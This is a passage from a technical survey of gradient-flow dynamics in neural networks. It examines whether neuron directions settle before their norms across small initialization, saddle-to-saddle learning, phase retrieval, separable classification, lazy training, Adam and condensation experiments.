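The constant η depends on the data and the starting direction but not on δ. For example, if η = 0.5, then ε = 0.0025 guarantees an overlap of 0.99. A smaller ε may require a longer time T, and therefore a larger C and a smaller δ. The same conclusion holds for each neuron in a network that is a sum of separate neurons.

The proof compares w(t)/δ with gradient flow on N_y alone. That flow either shrinks to zero or converges in direction, and if δ is small enough, the two stay close until the flow has nearly reached zero or its limiting direction. When L is above 2, Kumar and Haupt use the same comparison with time rescaled by δᴸ⁻². This version requires a smooth gradient, which excludes ReLU networks. In a simulation with three trained ReLU layers, the weights still came close to a KKT direction while their norm stayed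 small.

These theorems don't give a usable value for the largest permitted δ, and they don't show that the KKT point is the best one, or even a local maximum. The starting direction determines which KKT point the weights approach, and that point may be a poor one, as in the three-point example where every active positive neuron gathered in one direction.

For ReLU networks of degree 2, the theorem also assumes that gradient flow on N_y has only one possible path from the starting direction. Without this assumption, a neuron could stay at a kink for an arbitrary time, as Kumar and Haupt illustrate with the function u₁·|u₂|. Gradient flow starting at (1, 0) can stay there for any length of time before leaving, so no fixed time is long enough for every path to converge.

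### Turning again near a saddle

The same papers prove a version of the theorem near saddles where some but not all weights are zero. Training starts at a distance of order δ from the saddle. The saddle's non-zero weights must locally minimize the loss when the other weights are held at zero, and some further conditions must hold. The weights that are zero at the saddle then stay of order δ while they converge in direction to a KKT point of N_z, where z is now the residual at the saddle. As before, they may instead shrink almost to zero.

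This version assumes that the network's output is the sum of one part from the large weights and another from the small ones. Two-layer networks meet this condition because each neuron adds its own term to the output, but fully connected deep networks don't. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* removes the condition for smooth networks, because near the saddle the small weights add a homogeneous term to the output plus a much smaller remainder, which is enough for the argument.

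However, the theorem takes the direction of the small weights near the saddle as given. In real training, earlier stages have already changed that direction, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* describes it as difficult to predict what it will be when training reaches the saddle. A neuron may arrive almost exactly aligned with a direction that was good for the old residual but is bad for the new one. The worked example below shows how much this can matter.

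### From the origin to the first saddle

A theorem that ends while the weights are tiny cannot show where they go next. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, follow smooth networks through the escape from zero. They assume that the KKT point w* is a strict local maximum on the sphere with N(w*) > 0. As δ shrinks, training then follows the same path away from zero as if it had started exactly along w*, apart from a shift in time. For L = 2, the time to escape is about

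ln(1/δ)/(2N(w*)).

If that path ends at a saddle, training passes close to the saddle. Neurons whose weights are zero in w* stay small until then, so they can still turn towards the next feature.

The theorem requires a strict maximum, which rules out some ties. Suppose L = 2 and two neurons have aligned with equally good directions. N is the same however the norm is divided between them, so no division is a strict maximum and the theorem doesn't apply. The two neurons grow at the same exponential rate, so the ratio of their norms stays constant.

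For L = 3, the larger neuron grows much faster than the smaller one. According to the growth equation in the earlier table, a neuron that starts with norm 0.001 reaches 0.5 at time 998. A neuron with the same correlation but half the initial norm has only reached 0.001 by then.

This explains why many more neurons grew together in Kumar and Haupt's experiments with ReLU (L = 2) than with a squared activation (L = 3). When they trained 50 squared-activation neurons on data from a two-neuron teacher, only one had appreciable weights just before the loss first dropped, and the others were still small at the next saddle.

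They also give an example with two weights and the loss

(w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)².

Starting from δ = 0.001 with w₁ = w₂, the weight vector turns towards the first axis. At time 0.3 it is 1.6 degrees from that axis and has length 0.086. It then approaches the saddle at (2, 0) before moving to the minimum at (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the axis. The weight vector therefore keeps its early direction only until the second weight grows.

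In the exact solution, w₁ grows like e^(16t) and w₂ like e^(4t) while they are small, so they escape at about ln(1/δ)/16 and ln(1/δ)/4, or 0.43 and 1.73. Both times are measured from the start of training, so the paper's text is wrong to add the first to the second. The second weight is already growing while the first escapes, and it keeps that growth afterward.

### Alternating Gradient Flows as an algorithm

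Kunin and colleagues turn the cycle into an algorithm for two-layer networks called Alternating Gradient Flows. It divides neurons into dormant ones, with norms near zero, and active ones, which determine the residual. A dormant neuron's utility U is the average product of its output and the residual, so U is the neural correlation function with the residual in place of the labels.

All neurons start dormant. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

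1. **Utility maximization.** Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility on the unit sphere, independently of the others. The algorithm tracks how much its norm would have grown, and the first neuron whose norm reaches 1 becomes active.
2. **Cost minimization.** The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss until they reach a stationary point, with the dormant neurons held at zero. This gives a new residual and therefore a new utility for each dormant neuron.

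The algorithm stops when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a local minimum. An active neuron can become dormant again if the second step brings it back near zero.

The activation time depends on direction and norm together. Define the accumulated utility as

A(t) = the integral of L·U(w̄) from time 0 to time t.

For L = 2, A equals the increase in log r, so a neuron with starting norm r₀ activates when A reaches log(1/r₀). For L above 2, it activates when A reaches (r₀²⁻ᴸ − 1)/(L − 2).

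A badly aligned neuron accumulates little utility, so a neuron that aligns quickly with a moderately good direction can activate before one that turns slowly towards a better direction.

### Two cycles on a diagonal network

A diagonal linear network computes β₁x₁ + … + β_dx_d, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Each pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) acts as a neuron with L = 2, and its direction is the angle of the pair in the plane. When the two weights have equal size, this angle is 45° for a positive coefficient and −45° for a negative one.

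Let gᵢ be the average of xᵢ times the residual. Gradient flow gives duᵢ/dt = gᵢvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = gᵢuᵢ. Kunin and colleagues start every pair at (√2·α, 0), and the exact solution is then

uᵢ = √2·α·cosh(Xᵢ), vᵢ = √2·α·sinh(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the integral of gᵢ over time. One number therefore determines both direction and norm. The tangent of the angle is tanh(Xᵢ), the squared norm is 2α²cosh(2Xᵢ), and the accumulated utility is ½·log cosh(2Xᵢ). The norm reaches 1 when Xᵢ is very close to log(1/α) or −log(1/α).

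For our example, take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ½, the target y = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, and α = 0.0001.

At the start, g₁ = 1.75 and g₂ = 0.5. Although the second coefficient should be negative, g₂ is positive because x₂ is correlated with x₁ and x₁ matters more. Both neurons turn towards 45°. Neuron 1 has an overlap of 0.99 with that direction at time 0.56 and activates at log(1/α)/1.75, or 5.26. If it had started aligned, it would have activated 0.2 time units earlier.

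The algorithm now minimizes the loss over neuron 1 alone, which gives β₁ = 1.75. At this saddle g₁ is zero and g₂ is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.75 = −0.375, so neuron 2 has to turn around. These values come from the gradient-flow equations, with an approximation for the final stage:

| Time | β₁ | Angle of neuron 2 | Norm of neuron 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 0.00014 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 44° | 0.00074 | 1.61 |
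| 5.7 | 1.00 | 45° | 0.0014 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 44° | 0.00068 | 0.094 |
| 13.1 | 1.75 | 0° | 0.00014 | 0.094 |
| 15.7 | 1.75 | −37° | 0.00027 | 0.094 |
| 30 | 1.75 | −45° | 0.056 | 0.093 |
| 45 | 2.00 | −45° | 1.00 | 0.000 |

Neuron 2 first shrinks back to its starting norm, because its utility is negative until it has turned far enough. It reaches an overlap of 0.99 with its final direction at time 15.7 and half its final norm at about time 36. Its direction still settles before its norm, but in a weaker sense than for neuron 1.

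Neuron 1's turning time doesn't depend on α, so the ratio of its turning time to its growing time goes to zero as α shrinks. By the time neuron 1 activates, X₂ has grown in proportion to log(1/α), and neuron 2 must reverse all of that growth before it can change sign. Neuron 2's turning time therefore grows like log(1/α), and its ratio approaches 1/3. Thus the strong version of the order, which holds for a first feature when L = 2, can fail for a later one.

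The algorithm predicts that the two activations occur at times 0.571 and 4.0, in units of log(1/α). For α = 0.0001, gradient flow brings each coefficient halfway to its next plateau at 0.610 and 4.09. For α = 0.00000001, the times are 0.591 and 4.04, so the gap between predicted and measured times roughly halves when log(1/α) doubles.

### Proofs, conjectures and simulations

For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches gradient flow in the limit as α goes to zero. Pesme and Flammarion had already worked out the sequence of saddles and activation times in this limit for inputs without special linear dependencies, and the algorithm gives the same sequence. In simulations by Kunin and colleagues, the loss curves approach the predicted steps as α shrinks.

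In fully connected linear networks, individual neurons have no special meaning, because mixing the hidden neurons with any invertible matrix and undoing the mixing in the output layer leaves the function unchanged. The algorithm instead follows singular modes, which are pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called its singular value.

Kunin and colleagues conjecture that gradient flow learns these modes one at a time, and give formulas for the loss and time at each step. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a mode with singular value σ appears at time log(1/α)/σ and lowers the loss by σ²/2. Their simulations with correlated inputs also follow the predicted steps closely.

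*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, in finite dimension, these networks learn modes one after another. The singular vectors converge first, while the network's singular values are still small. If each mode starts at size ρ and time is measured in units of log(1/ρ), a mode with singular value σ activates at time 1/(2σ), so modes with singular values 2, 1 and 0.5 activate at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The network's output barely changes between activations, and the duration of each jump doesn't grow as ρ shrinks.

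The evidence for nonlinear networks is less complete. Kunin and colleagues study a network with squared activations and trained output weights (L = 3) that adds two whole numbers modulo p. The network receives each number as a cyclic shift of a fixed template vector. They prove that a small neuron's utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency in the template, so almost every neuron turns towards the best direction in this case. Six or more neurons aligned with a frequency can fit it completely, which removes that frequency from the residual.

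With p = 20 and frequencies of amplitude 10, 5 and 2.5, the predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. In a simulation with 18 neurons, the network learned the frequencies in that order, and the algorithm, run from the same starting weights, closely tracked the strength of each frequency. The derivation assumes that a whole group of aligned neurons activates at once. It also treats alignment as instantaneous, but alignment takes time when L = 3, so the derivation gives only a lower limit for each waiting time. That limit is inversely proportional to the cube of the amplitude, because a neuron's maximum utility is proportional to that cube.

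For ReLU networks on orthogonal data, Town and colleagues prove that training approaches a sequence of jumps between saddles as the initialization shrinks. They assume that every input has a suitable neuron, that no two neurons start with the same relevant activation pattern, and that the next neuron to grow is always unique. They expect that grouping neurons with matching patterns would remove the second assumption.

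No proof covers the full sequence for general homogeneous networks. In the experiments in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, training moved from one saddle to another, and neurons that had become negligible stayed negligible between saddles. The paper's theorems cover only the approach to the first saddle and the change of direction near a given saddle. The paper also builds a training method on this pattern, which repeatedly adds a neuron in a direction that correlates well with the residual and then trains the enlarged network.

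Learning features in sequence does not by itself show that neurons turned while they were small. Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss can also fall in order of Hermite degree from a standard initialization, where the aligned neurons gain norm while others lose it.

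## When magnitude settles first, or both move together

A network's total norm can settle long before its neurons align with the target's directions, even when the starting weights are of ordinary size. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a target that is a sum of r perpendicular features of strength 1. The student's output is the average of n neurons, each computing ‖w‖²σ(⟨w̄, x⟩), and every neuron starts in a random direction with a norm close to 1. The activation is even, like |z|, and has a non-zero average under Gaussian inputs.

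### Fitting the mean with random directions

The non-zero average lets the norm go first. If we split the square loss by Hermite degree, the degree-0 part is

½c₀²(Q − r)²,

where c₀ is the average of σ and Q is the average squared norm of the neurons. No direction appears in this term. Q starts near 1 and has to reach r, and while it is far below r, this term dominates the gradient and lengthens every neuron by the same factor. Leaving out weight decay, Zhou and colleagues obtain

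dQ/dt ≈ 4c₀²·Q·(r − Q),

the logistic growth we have met before. It takes a time of order 1/r, up to logarithms, and meanwhile the squared entries of each direction change by a relative amount of at most order (log d)/r.

For σ(z) = |z| and 20 features, the mean makes up 97% of the target's average squared value. The degree-2 part makes up 2.4%, and the higher-degree parts make up 0.3%. A network with random directions can therefore remove most of the loss just by adjusting its norms.

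The loss then falls in two further stages. The table gives the order of the times in the theorem and our rough estimates for σ(z) = |z|, 100 input dimensions, 20 features and 250 neurons, without weight decay.

| Stage | Time in the theorem | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Q reaches 90% of r | 1/r | 0.1 |
| 90% of Q lies in the target subspace | 1 | 8 |
| The best-placed neurons align with single features | r | about 20 more |

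### Competition for a fixed total

Once Q is close to r, the degree-0 term resists any change in the total. A weight can then grow only if others shrink. Let β₁ be the average squared weight along one target direction and β₂ the same quantity for a direction outside the target subspace. The degree-2 term favours the target directions, and the ratio β₂/β₁ shrinks at the relative rate

4c₂²(1 − β₁ + β₂),

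where c₂ is the coefficient of h₂ in σ. With 20 features in 100 dimensions, 20% of Q starts inside the target subspace. Holding Q fixed and integrating, we find that the share reaches 50% at time 1.3 and 90% at time 7.7. The last part is slow because the advantage fades as β₁ approaches 1, and the share outside the subspace then falls only like 1/t. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights a little, keeps β₁ slightly below 1. The advantage then never disappears, and the outside share falls exponentially.

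At the end of this stage, each neuron lies almost entirely in the target subspace but still points in its random starting direction within it. The higher-degree terms now act as they did for a tiny neuron with an h₄ activation. The best-placed neuron starts with a squared overlap of about 2·log(n)/r with its feature and takes time of order r/log n to align. The aligned neurons then gain norm while the others lose it, and the total again stays almost fixed.

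The theorem concerns a modified gradient flow that includes weight decay until near the end of training. For a short interval after the directions have been found, neurons above a certain norm also move n times faster than usual. The weight decay speeds up the transfer between directions, and the faster movement shortens the final growth of the aligned neurons. The theorem also requires at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples. The number of features, r, must lie between about log²d and log³d, with further logarithmic factors on both sides. Taken literally, these bounds allow no value of r until d has about 700,000 digits, so the result describes limiting behavior as d grows and does not apply to networks that could be trained in practice.

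The simulation by Zhou and colleagues is much closer to practice. They ran ordinary gradient descent with 100 dimensions, 20 features, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, whereas the theorem would require a million neurons and more than a million examples. The total squared norm stabilized quickly, then moved into the target subspace, and finally concentrated on aligned neurons. So the stages don't seem to depend on the theorem's modifications, at least in this case.

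### Does a large neuron still have to be aligned?

The total norm settles first, but we cannot infer from this how a single neuron behaves. In the proof, Zhou and colleagues use a condition very similar to the one in the small-initialization theorem for orthogonal features. At any time in the later stages, a neuron that started with a near-maximal overlap either has a norm below a threshold or is almost exactly aligned with its feature. The norms of the remaining neurons stay at about √r or less, up to a very slowly growing factor.

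The proof applies to an idealized network, averaged over the symmetries of the target. Another lemma bounds the distance between each real neuron and its idealized counterpart as a fraction of the neuron's norm. A large neuron in the real network must therefore also be nearly aligned, though within a looser tolerance.

"Large" here means much larger than √r, and every neuron has already grown from 1 to √r without turning. Whether that counts as most of its growth depends on how many neurons end up sharing a feature. To reproduce a feature of strength 1, the squared norms of the neurons aligned with it must add up to n. With 250 neurons and 20 features, the possibilities include:

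| Neurons per feature | Final norm of each | Norm before turning, as a share of the final norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 28% |
| 4 | 7.9 | 57% |
| 12.5 (all neurons used) | 4.5 | 100% |

When a single neuron learns each feature, its direction settles before its norm reaches half its final value, but when four neurons share a feature equally, each reaches half its final norm before turning. The theorem assumes a million neurons or more, with only a few per feature. In that setting √r is a tiny fraction of the final norm, so direction settles first for the neurons that learn the features. The simulation uses 250 neurons, and its plots show only totals over groups of neurons, so we can't tell from them whether direction or norm settles first at that size.

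### Output weights that adapt quickly

Magnitude can also run ahead because the output layer learns faster than the hidden layer. Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2025), in *Joint Learning in the Gaussian Single Index Model*, study a student f(⟨w, x⟩) in which w always has length 1 and f is itself trainable. They write f = b₀h₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …, so the coefficients bⱼ do the job of output weights. If the target has coefficients bⱼ*, gradient flow on the population loss gives

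dbⱼ/dt = bⱼ*·mʲ − bⱼ,

dm/dt = (1 − m²) × the sum of j·bⱼ·bⱼ*·mʲ⁻¹ over all j ≥ 1,

where m is the overlap.

Suppose the target is the single term hₖ. Within a few time units, bₖ moves close to mᵏ, which is the best coefficient for the current direction. Since m starts near 1/√d, this value is almost zero. For k ≥ 2 the overlap then grows at a speed of only about k·m²ᵏ⁻¹, instead of the k·mᵏ⁻¹ that it would have if bₖ were fixed at 1. Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer prove that the search takes a time of order dᵏ⁻¹. For a typical starting overlap in 1,000 dimensions, and ignoring the brief effect of the starting coefficients, we get:

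| k | Search time, coefficient fixed at 1 | Search time, coefficient learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 250 |
| 3 | 11 | 83,000 |
| 4 | 125 | 42 million |

The coefficient settles almost immediately onto the best value for the current direction, but that value keeps changing and reaches its final level of 1 only when the direction converges. When we integrate the equations for k = 2, the coefficient passes ½ at an overlap of about 0.88 and is about 0.77 at an overlap of 0.99. After a search of about 250 time units, the coefficient and direction converge within a few time units of each other.

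Here the hidden vector has length 1 throughout, so this is not a case of its norm growing early. When its coefficient shrinks, the gradient on the vector weakens and it turns more slowly. In a balanced ReLU neuron, a small output weight doesn't slow the turn, because the hidden weight vector is short as well. The fixed-length case resembles the "downstream" start, where the hidden weights are larger than the output weight and the direction is the slow variable.

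In return, learning the coefficient lets the student recover from a negative starting overlap. If the coefficient is fixed and k is odd and at least 3, such an overlap stalls at zero. A learned coefficient becomes negative too, so the student turns to −u and represents the same function, because the two sign changes cancel when k is odd.

When k = 1, by contrast, the random starting coefficient b₁ moves the overlap away from zero before b₁ has had time to shrink. The direction and the coefficients converge together in a time independent of the dimension.

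Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer also trained a version on 100,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with target 2h₂, and the overlap and coefficient behaved much as the equations predict. Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien (2023), in *On Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, take the separation of speeds to its limit for targets with several directions: at every moment, they replace f by the best function for the current subspace. With one direction, this leaves the loss

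½ × the sum of (bⱼ*)²(1 − m²ʲ),

which explains the slower search, since the overlap now enters through m²ʲ rather than mʲ. With several directions, the student finds the subspace in steps, and leaving a saddle takes a time of order dˢ⁻¹, where s is the information exponent of the part learned next. Bietti and colleagues also keep the student's directions perpendicular and of length 1, so their timescales compare a function with a subspace, not the norm of a neuron with its direction.

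### Phase retrieval from ordinary-sized weights

A single neuron with a free norm can behave similarly in phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a vector from the squares of its inner products with known vectors. This problem arises in imaging, where detectors record a wave's intensity but not its phase. In our terms, student and teacher are both single neurons with the activation z². As we saw earlier, the constant part of z² lets such a neuron grow from a small start before it has turned.

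Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, start the student with almost the same norm as the teacher. They prove that ordinary gradient descent gets close to the teacher in O(log d) steps and then converges exponentially, even though it reuses the same examples at every step. This requires only about d times a power of log d examples.

With unlimited data and small steps, their equations for the component A along a teacher of norm 1 and the length B of the perpendicular part become

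dA/dt = 3(1 − r²)A,

dB/dt = (1 − 3r²)B,

where r² = A² + B². The relative growth rates of A and B differ by exactly 2 at every norm, so A/B grows like e^(2t) whatever the norm does. We can also combine the equations into one for the norm:

d(r²)/dt = 2r²(1 + 2m² − 3r²).

The norm therefore moves towards √((1 + 2m²)/3), the best norm for the current overlap m. At m = 0 this is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is the norm at the saddle. At m = 1 it is 1. The equations have an exact solution, and for a typical start in 1,000 dimensions it gives:

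| Time | Overlap | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 3.0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The norm falls most of the way to its saddle value before the overlap has grown much. It gets closer to that value in higher dimensions, where the overlap takes longer to grow. In a million dimensions, the lowest norm is 0.58, at an overlap of about 0.08. Chen and colleagues point out that the student never reaches the saddle, because A keeps growing.

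The usual threshold of half the target norm can't be used here because the norm never drops below it. Instead, we measure when each quantity comes within 1% of its final value, which is at time 2.70 for the overlap and 2.87 for the norm. From then on, 1 − r is about twice 1 − m, so both converge at about the same rate. With the step size of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues use in their experiments, time 2.7 is 27 steps, which fits the "few tens of iterations" they observed before the error began to fall steadily.

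The average label equals the square of the target's norm, so the norm is easy to find without knowing the target's direction. Chen and colleagues use this to choose the starting norm from the data. The degree-0 term of Zhou's model contains the same kind of information.

### Classification, where the norm never settles

The logistic loss, which is standard in classification, has no target scale. Once a linear predictor ⟨w, x⟩ classifies every training example correctly, making w longer always reduces the loss, so the norm grows forever. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that the direction of w still converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The distance to this limit shrinks at a rate of 1/log t for almost every data set, and more slowly for some degenerate ones.

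We can see where the logarithm comes from in an example that has an exact solution. Take ten examples and multiply each input by its label, ±1. Suppose that nine of the results are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). With the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss on well-classified examples, gradient flow from zero gives

w₁ = log(1 + 0.9t) and w₂ = log(1 + 0.1t).

Both weights grow like log t, because each correctly classified example contributes a gradient that shrinks exponentially as its weight grows. The difference between the weights approaches log 9, about 2.2. The maximum-margin direction has w₁ = w₂, so the angle between the weight vector and that direction is roughly log 9 / (2 log t).

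| Time | Norm | Angle to the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 38° |
| 1 | 0.65 | 37° |
| 10 | 2.4 | 28° |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 11° |
| 1,000,000 | 17.9 | 5.0° |
| 10¹² | 37.4 | 2.4° |

The overlap reaches 0.99 at about time 7,400 and 0.999 only at about 1.5 × 10¹¹. A growing time cannot be defined because there is no final norm to compare with.

The same run also aligns early with a different direction. While w is tiny, the gradient is the average of y·x, which is (0.9, 0.1) here. A small starting vector would turn to that direction almost at once and keep it until its norm was around 1. Every example has equal weight in this average, so the nine identical ones dominate it. The late direction depends only on how far the closest examples are from the boundary, not on how often each one occurs. "Direction before norm" describes the early stage of such a run. In the late stage,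 the direction improves only if the norm keeps growing.

*Directional Convergence Analysis under Spherically Symmetric Distribution* (Lin and Zhang, 2021) summarizes earlier work on homogeneous networks, which shows that once the network has classified all the training data correctly, the norm diverges and the direction converges to a KKT point of a margin problem. The theorems about early training also lead to KKT points, but of a different optimization problem, defined by the neural correlation function. A neuron that has reached one kind of KKT point may therefore still have to turn to reach the other.

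The slow convergence depends on the step size and the data. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that for linear predictors with the exponential loss, larger steps that make up for the vanishing gradient improve the rate from 1/log t to log(t)/√t. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.11 and 0.09 after 10,000 steps, and 0.07 and 0.014 after a million.

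Lin and Zhang find a case in which the direction wins clearly even though the norm still grows forever. Their inputs have a distribution that is the same in every direction, and a unit vector v determines the labels through the sign of ⟨v, x⟩. Some inputs then lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the margin is zero. The part of the gradient that turns w has length

c·sin θ/π

at every norm, where θ is the angle between w and v and c is the average length of an input's projection onto a plane. In the ten-example data set, the whole gradient faded as the norm grew. Here, inputs near the boundary remain misclassified until θ is zero, and they keep turning w.

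Lin and Zhang prove that 1 − cos θ falls at least as fast as e^(−C√t) for some constant C. For Gaussian inputs, we can estimate from their equations that the norm eventually grows like 1.25·t^(1/3) and the angle shrinks like e^(−0.48·t^(2/3)). By time 100, the norm is still below 6, but the angle has shrunk by a factor of more than 10,000. Lin and Zhang also prove a related result for two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights of opposite sign, for half the starting positions.

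### Wide networks whose neurons barely move

In the lazy regime, neither direction nor norm changes much. Lin and Zhang note that most analyses of very wide networks work in this regime, where training resembles linear regression.

Width can have this effect because each neuron in a wide network needs to move only slightly to change the output. Suppose that n neurons start with norm 1 and the network divides the sum of their outputs by √n. If every neuron moves a distance δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about δ√n, so changing the output by 1 requires each neuron to move only about 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons this distance is 0.01, which turns a neuron by at most about 0.6 degrees and changes its norm by at most 1%. The network can fit its data while a typical neuron's overlap with the target stays near 1/√d, so the neuron's direction never settles on the target.

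The division by √n matters as much as the width. Zhou and colleagues instead divide by n and multiply the gradient by n to compensate. Each neuron then has to move a distance of order 1 regardless of the network's width, which is why their neurons learn the features. They add that methods with fixed features would need more than polynomially many examples to learn targets like theirs.

With the logistic loss, the lazy description may stop applying, because the growing norm eventually takes the weights far from their starting values. Lin and Zhang cite experiments in which even a wide network's predictions kept changing after it had classified all the data correctly.

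### Large steps

All the comparisons so far assume small steps. One very large step can set the direction and the norm at once. In the one-neuron ReLU example, a single step of size 3.4 takes a tiny student to the teacher's norm of 1 but leaves it about 33 degrees from the teacher. A larger step would lengthen the student without reducing this angle. The norm therefore matches the teacher's first, and the direction needs further steps.

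When steps are large, the norm can also have to reach a certain size before the direction can settle. For the linear classifier with spherically symmetric inputs, Lin and Zhang give a condition under which every step of gradient descent reduces the angle to the target. With Gaussian inputs, the condition holds once the norm is larger than about 1.5 times the step size. A shorter weight vector may overshoot and turn away from the target. But the norm grows without limit, so for any bounded range of step sizes, the vector eventually becomes long enough for its direction to converge.

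### Adam

Most large networks train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. A weight with a tiny gradient can therefore take as large a step as any other. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* notes that adaptive methods such as Adam change the direction that training favours, but does not show whether direction or norm settles first.

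The small-weight argument does not carry over directly to Adam. Dividing a neuron's whole gradient by a single number would change how fast the neuron moves but not its path, and its direction would still settle first if the initial weights were small enough. Adam uses a different number for each weight, which changes the path as well.

Adam also largely removes the effect of starting with tiny weights. On the first step, it moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the full step size. With 10,000 inputs and a step size of 0.001, a neuron's norm is about 0.1 after one step, even if it started at 0.00001, so the long growth time that gradient flow needs for L = 2 mostly disappears. The neuron's new direction depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. If those entries look like random Gaussian numbers, the new direction's overlap with the gradient is about 0.8.

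On the ten-example data set, an idealized version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount at each step starts from zero and follows the line w₁ = w₂. It has the maximum-margin direction from the first step, while gradient flow takes until time 7,400 to come within 8 degrees of it. But the match between this line and the maximum-margin direction is a coincidence of the coordinates. If we rotate the inputs by 30 degrees, the maximum-margin direction rotates with them, but Adam's first steps still follow the old line, which is now 30 degrees off. The path of gradient descent would rotate with the data.

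## What experiments on trained networks show

The theorems assume small steps and simple data, but we can measure whether direction changes before norm in any training run with saved weights. Most published experiments instead measure something related, such as how many directions the neurons share or when the loss starts to fall.

### How to measure the order

For each hidden neuron, we save the incoming weights (including any bias) and the output weight at many points during the run. The neuron may turn in only a few steps, so the saved points should be close together early on. Real data sets usually have no known feature to compare with, so we use the neuron's own final direction as the reference. The usual thresholds are 0.99 for the overlap and half the final value for the norm.

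A single training run shows whether the direction or the norm of the weights changed first. To test whether small starting weights cause this order, we multiply them all by 0.1 and train again. If the network is homogeneous of degree 2, for example, the weights should take the same time to turn, and the time they take to grow should rise by a fixed amount.

The final direction is a safe reference only if training has finished. In the example with two perpendicular ReLU teachers, the students reach the bisector at time 0.004 and leave it much later. If we stopped that run at time 4, the bisector would look like the final direction, and we would record a turning time of 0.004 and a growing time of 0.7. The full run gives a turning time of 13.3 and a growing time of 1.1, which reverses the order.

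Averages over all neurons can mislead too. Suppose that 10 neurons out of 100 learn the target and the other 90 never move. Those 90 have an overlap of 1 with their final directions from the start, so the average overlap starts at about 0.9. It reaches 0.99 when the 10 that learn have an overlap of only 0.9, which puts them 26 degrees from their final directions. We should therefore compute the two times for each neuron and leave out those that contribute almost nothing at the end of training.

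Weight decay can also slowly increase a ReLU neuron's hidden weights w while shrinking its output weight a, or the reverse, which changes the norm ‖w‖ without changing the function. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by recording the amplitude |a|·‖w‖, which such rescaling cannot change. In a balanced neuron, where |a| = ‖w‖, the amplitude is the square of the norm, so it reaches half its final value when the norm reaches about 71% of its final value.

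### Which starting scales make neurons gather

Luo and colleagues used amplitude and direction to study condensation, in which many neurons gather onto a few directions. They asked how small the starting weights must be for condensation to happen as the number of neurons m grows. Maennel and colleagues had already seen condensation in 2018, as kinks sliding together.

How strongly the neurons gather depends mainly on κ, the typical size of one neuron's output at the start of training. If mκ is large, the network trains in the lazy regime. Strong gathering needs mκ to be far below 1, which is the earlier condition that m·rᴸ should be small.

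Their simplest experiment trains 1,000 ReLU neurons on four points with a one-dimensional input. Both layers start at the same scale, and a constant that divides the output sets κ. With κ = m^(−γ), the results were:

| γ | mκ for m = 1,000 | Learned curve | Neuron directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Jagged | Almost unchanged |
| 1 | 1 | Smooth, like a cubic spline | Weakly gathered |
| 1.75 | 0.006 | Straight segments | A few shared directions |

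Luo and colleagues prove that γ = 1 is the boundary when both layers start at the same scale. As m grows, the hidden weights' total change relative to their starting size becomes negligible if γ is below 1, and grows without limit if γ is above 1 and training fits the data. If the output weights start much smaller than the hidden weights, γ has to be larger still for the relative change to grow this way, because the output layer can otherwise grow and fit the data while the hidden weights barely move. This resembles the "downstream" start, where magnitude adjusts before direction.

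The theorem covers how far the weights move, but the evidence that their directions gather comes from experiments. On the four-point problem, with up to a million neurons, the weights gathered more sharply as the width increased above the boundary. Luo and colleagues also trained up to 250,000 neurons on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They could not plot directions in 784 dimensions, so they plotted each neuron's overlap with one fixed reference direction, and these overlaps gathered too. This is weaker evidence, because different directions can have the same overlap, and even random directions in 784 dimensions have overlaps within about 0.04 of zero.

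These plots compare the neurons before and after training. They show that the neurons ended up pointing in a few directions, but not whether they turned before they grew.

### How the activation limits the number of directions

In *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) looked at neurons early in training, before the loss had fallen to 70% of its starting value. They found that the number of directions depends on the activation's multiplicity p, the order of its first non-zero derivative at zero. The multiplicity is 1 for tanh, 2 for z·tanh(z) and 3 for z²·tanh(z), which behave like z, z² and z³ near zero.

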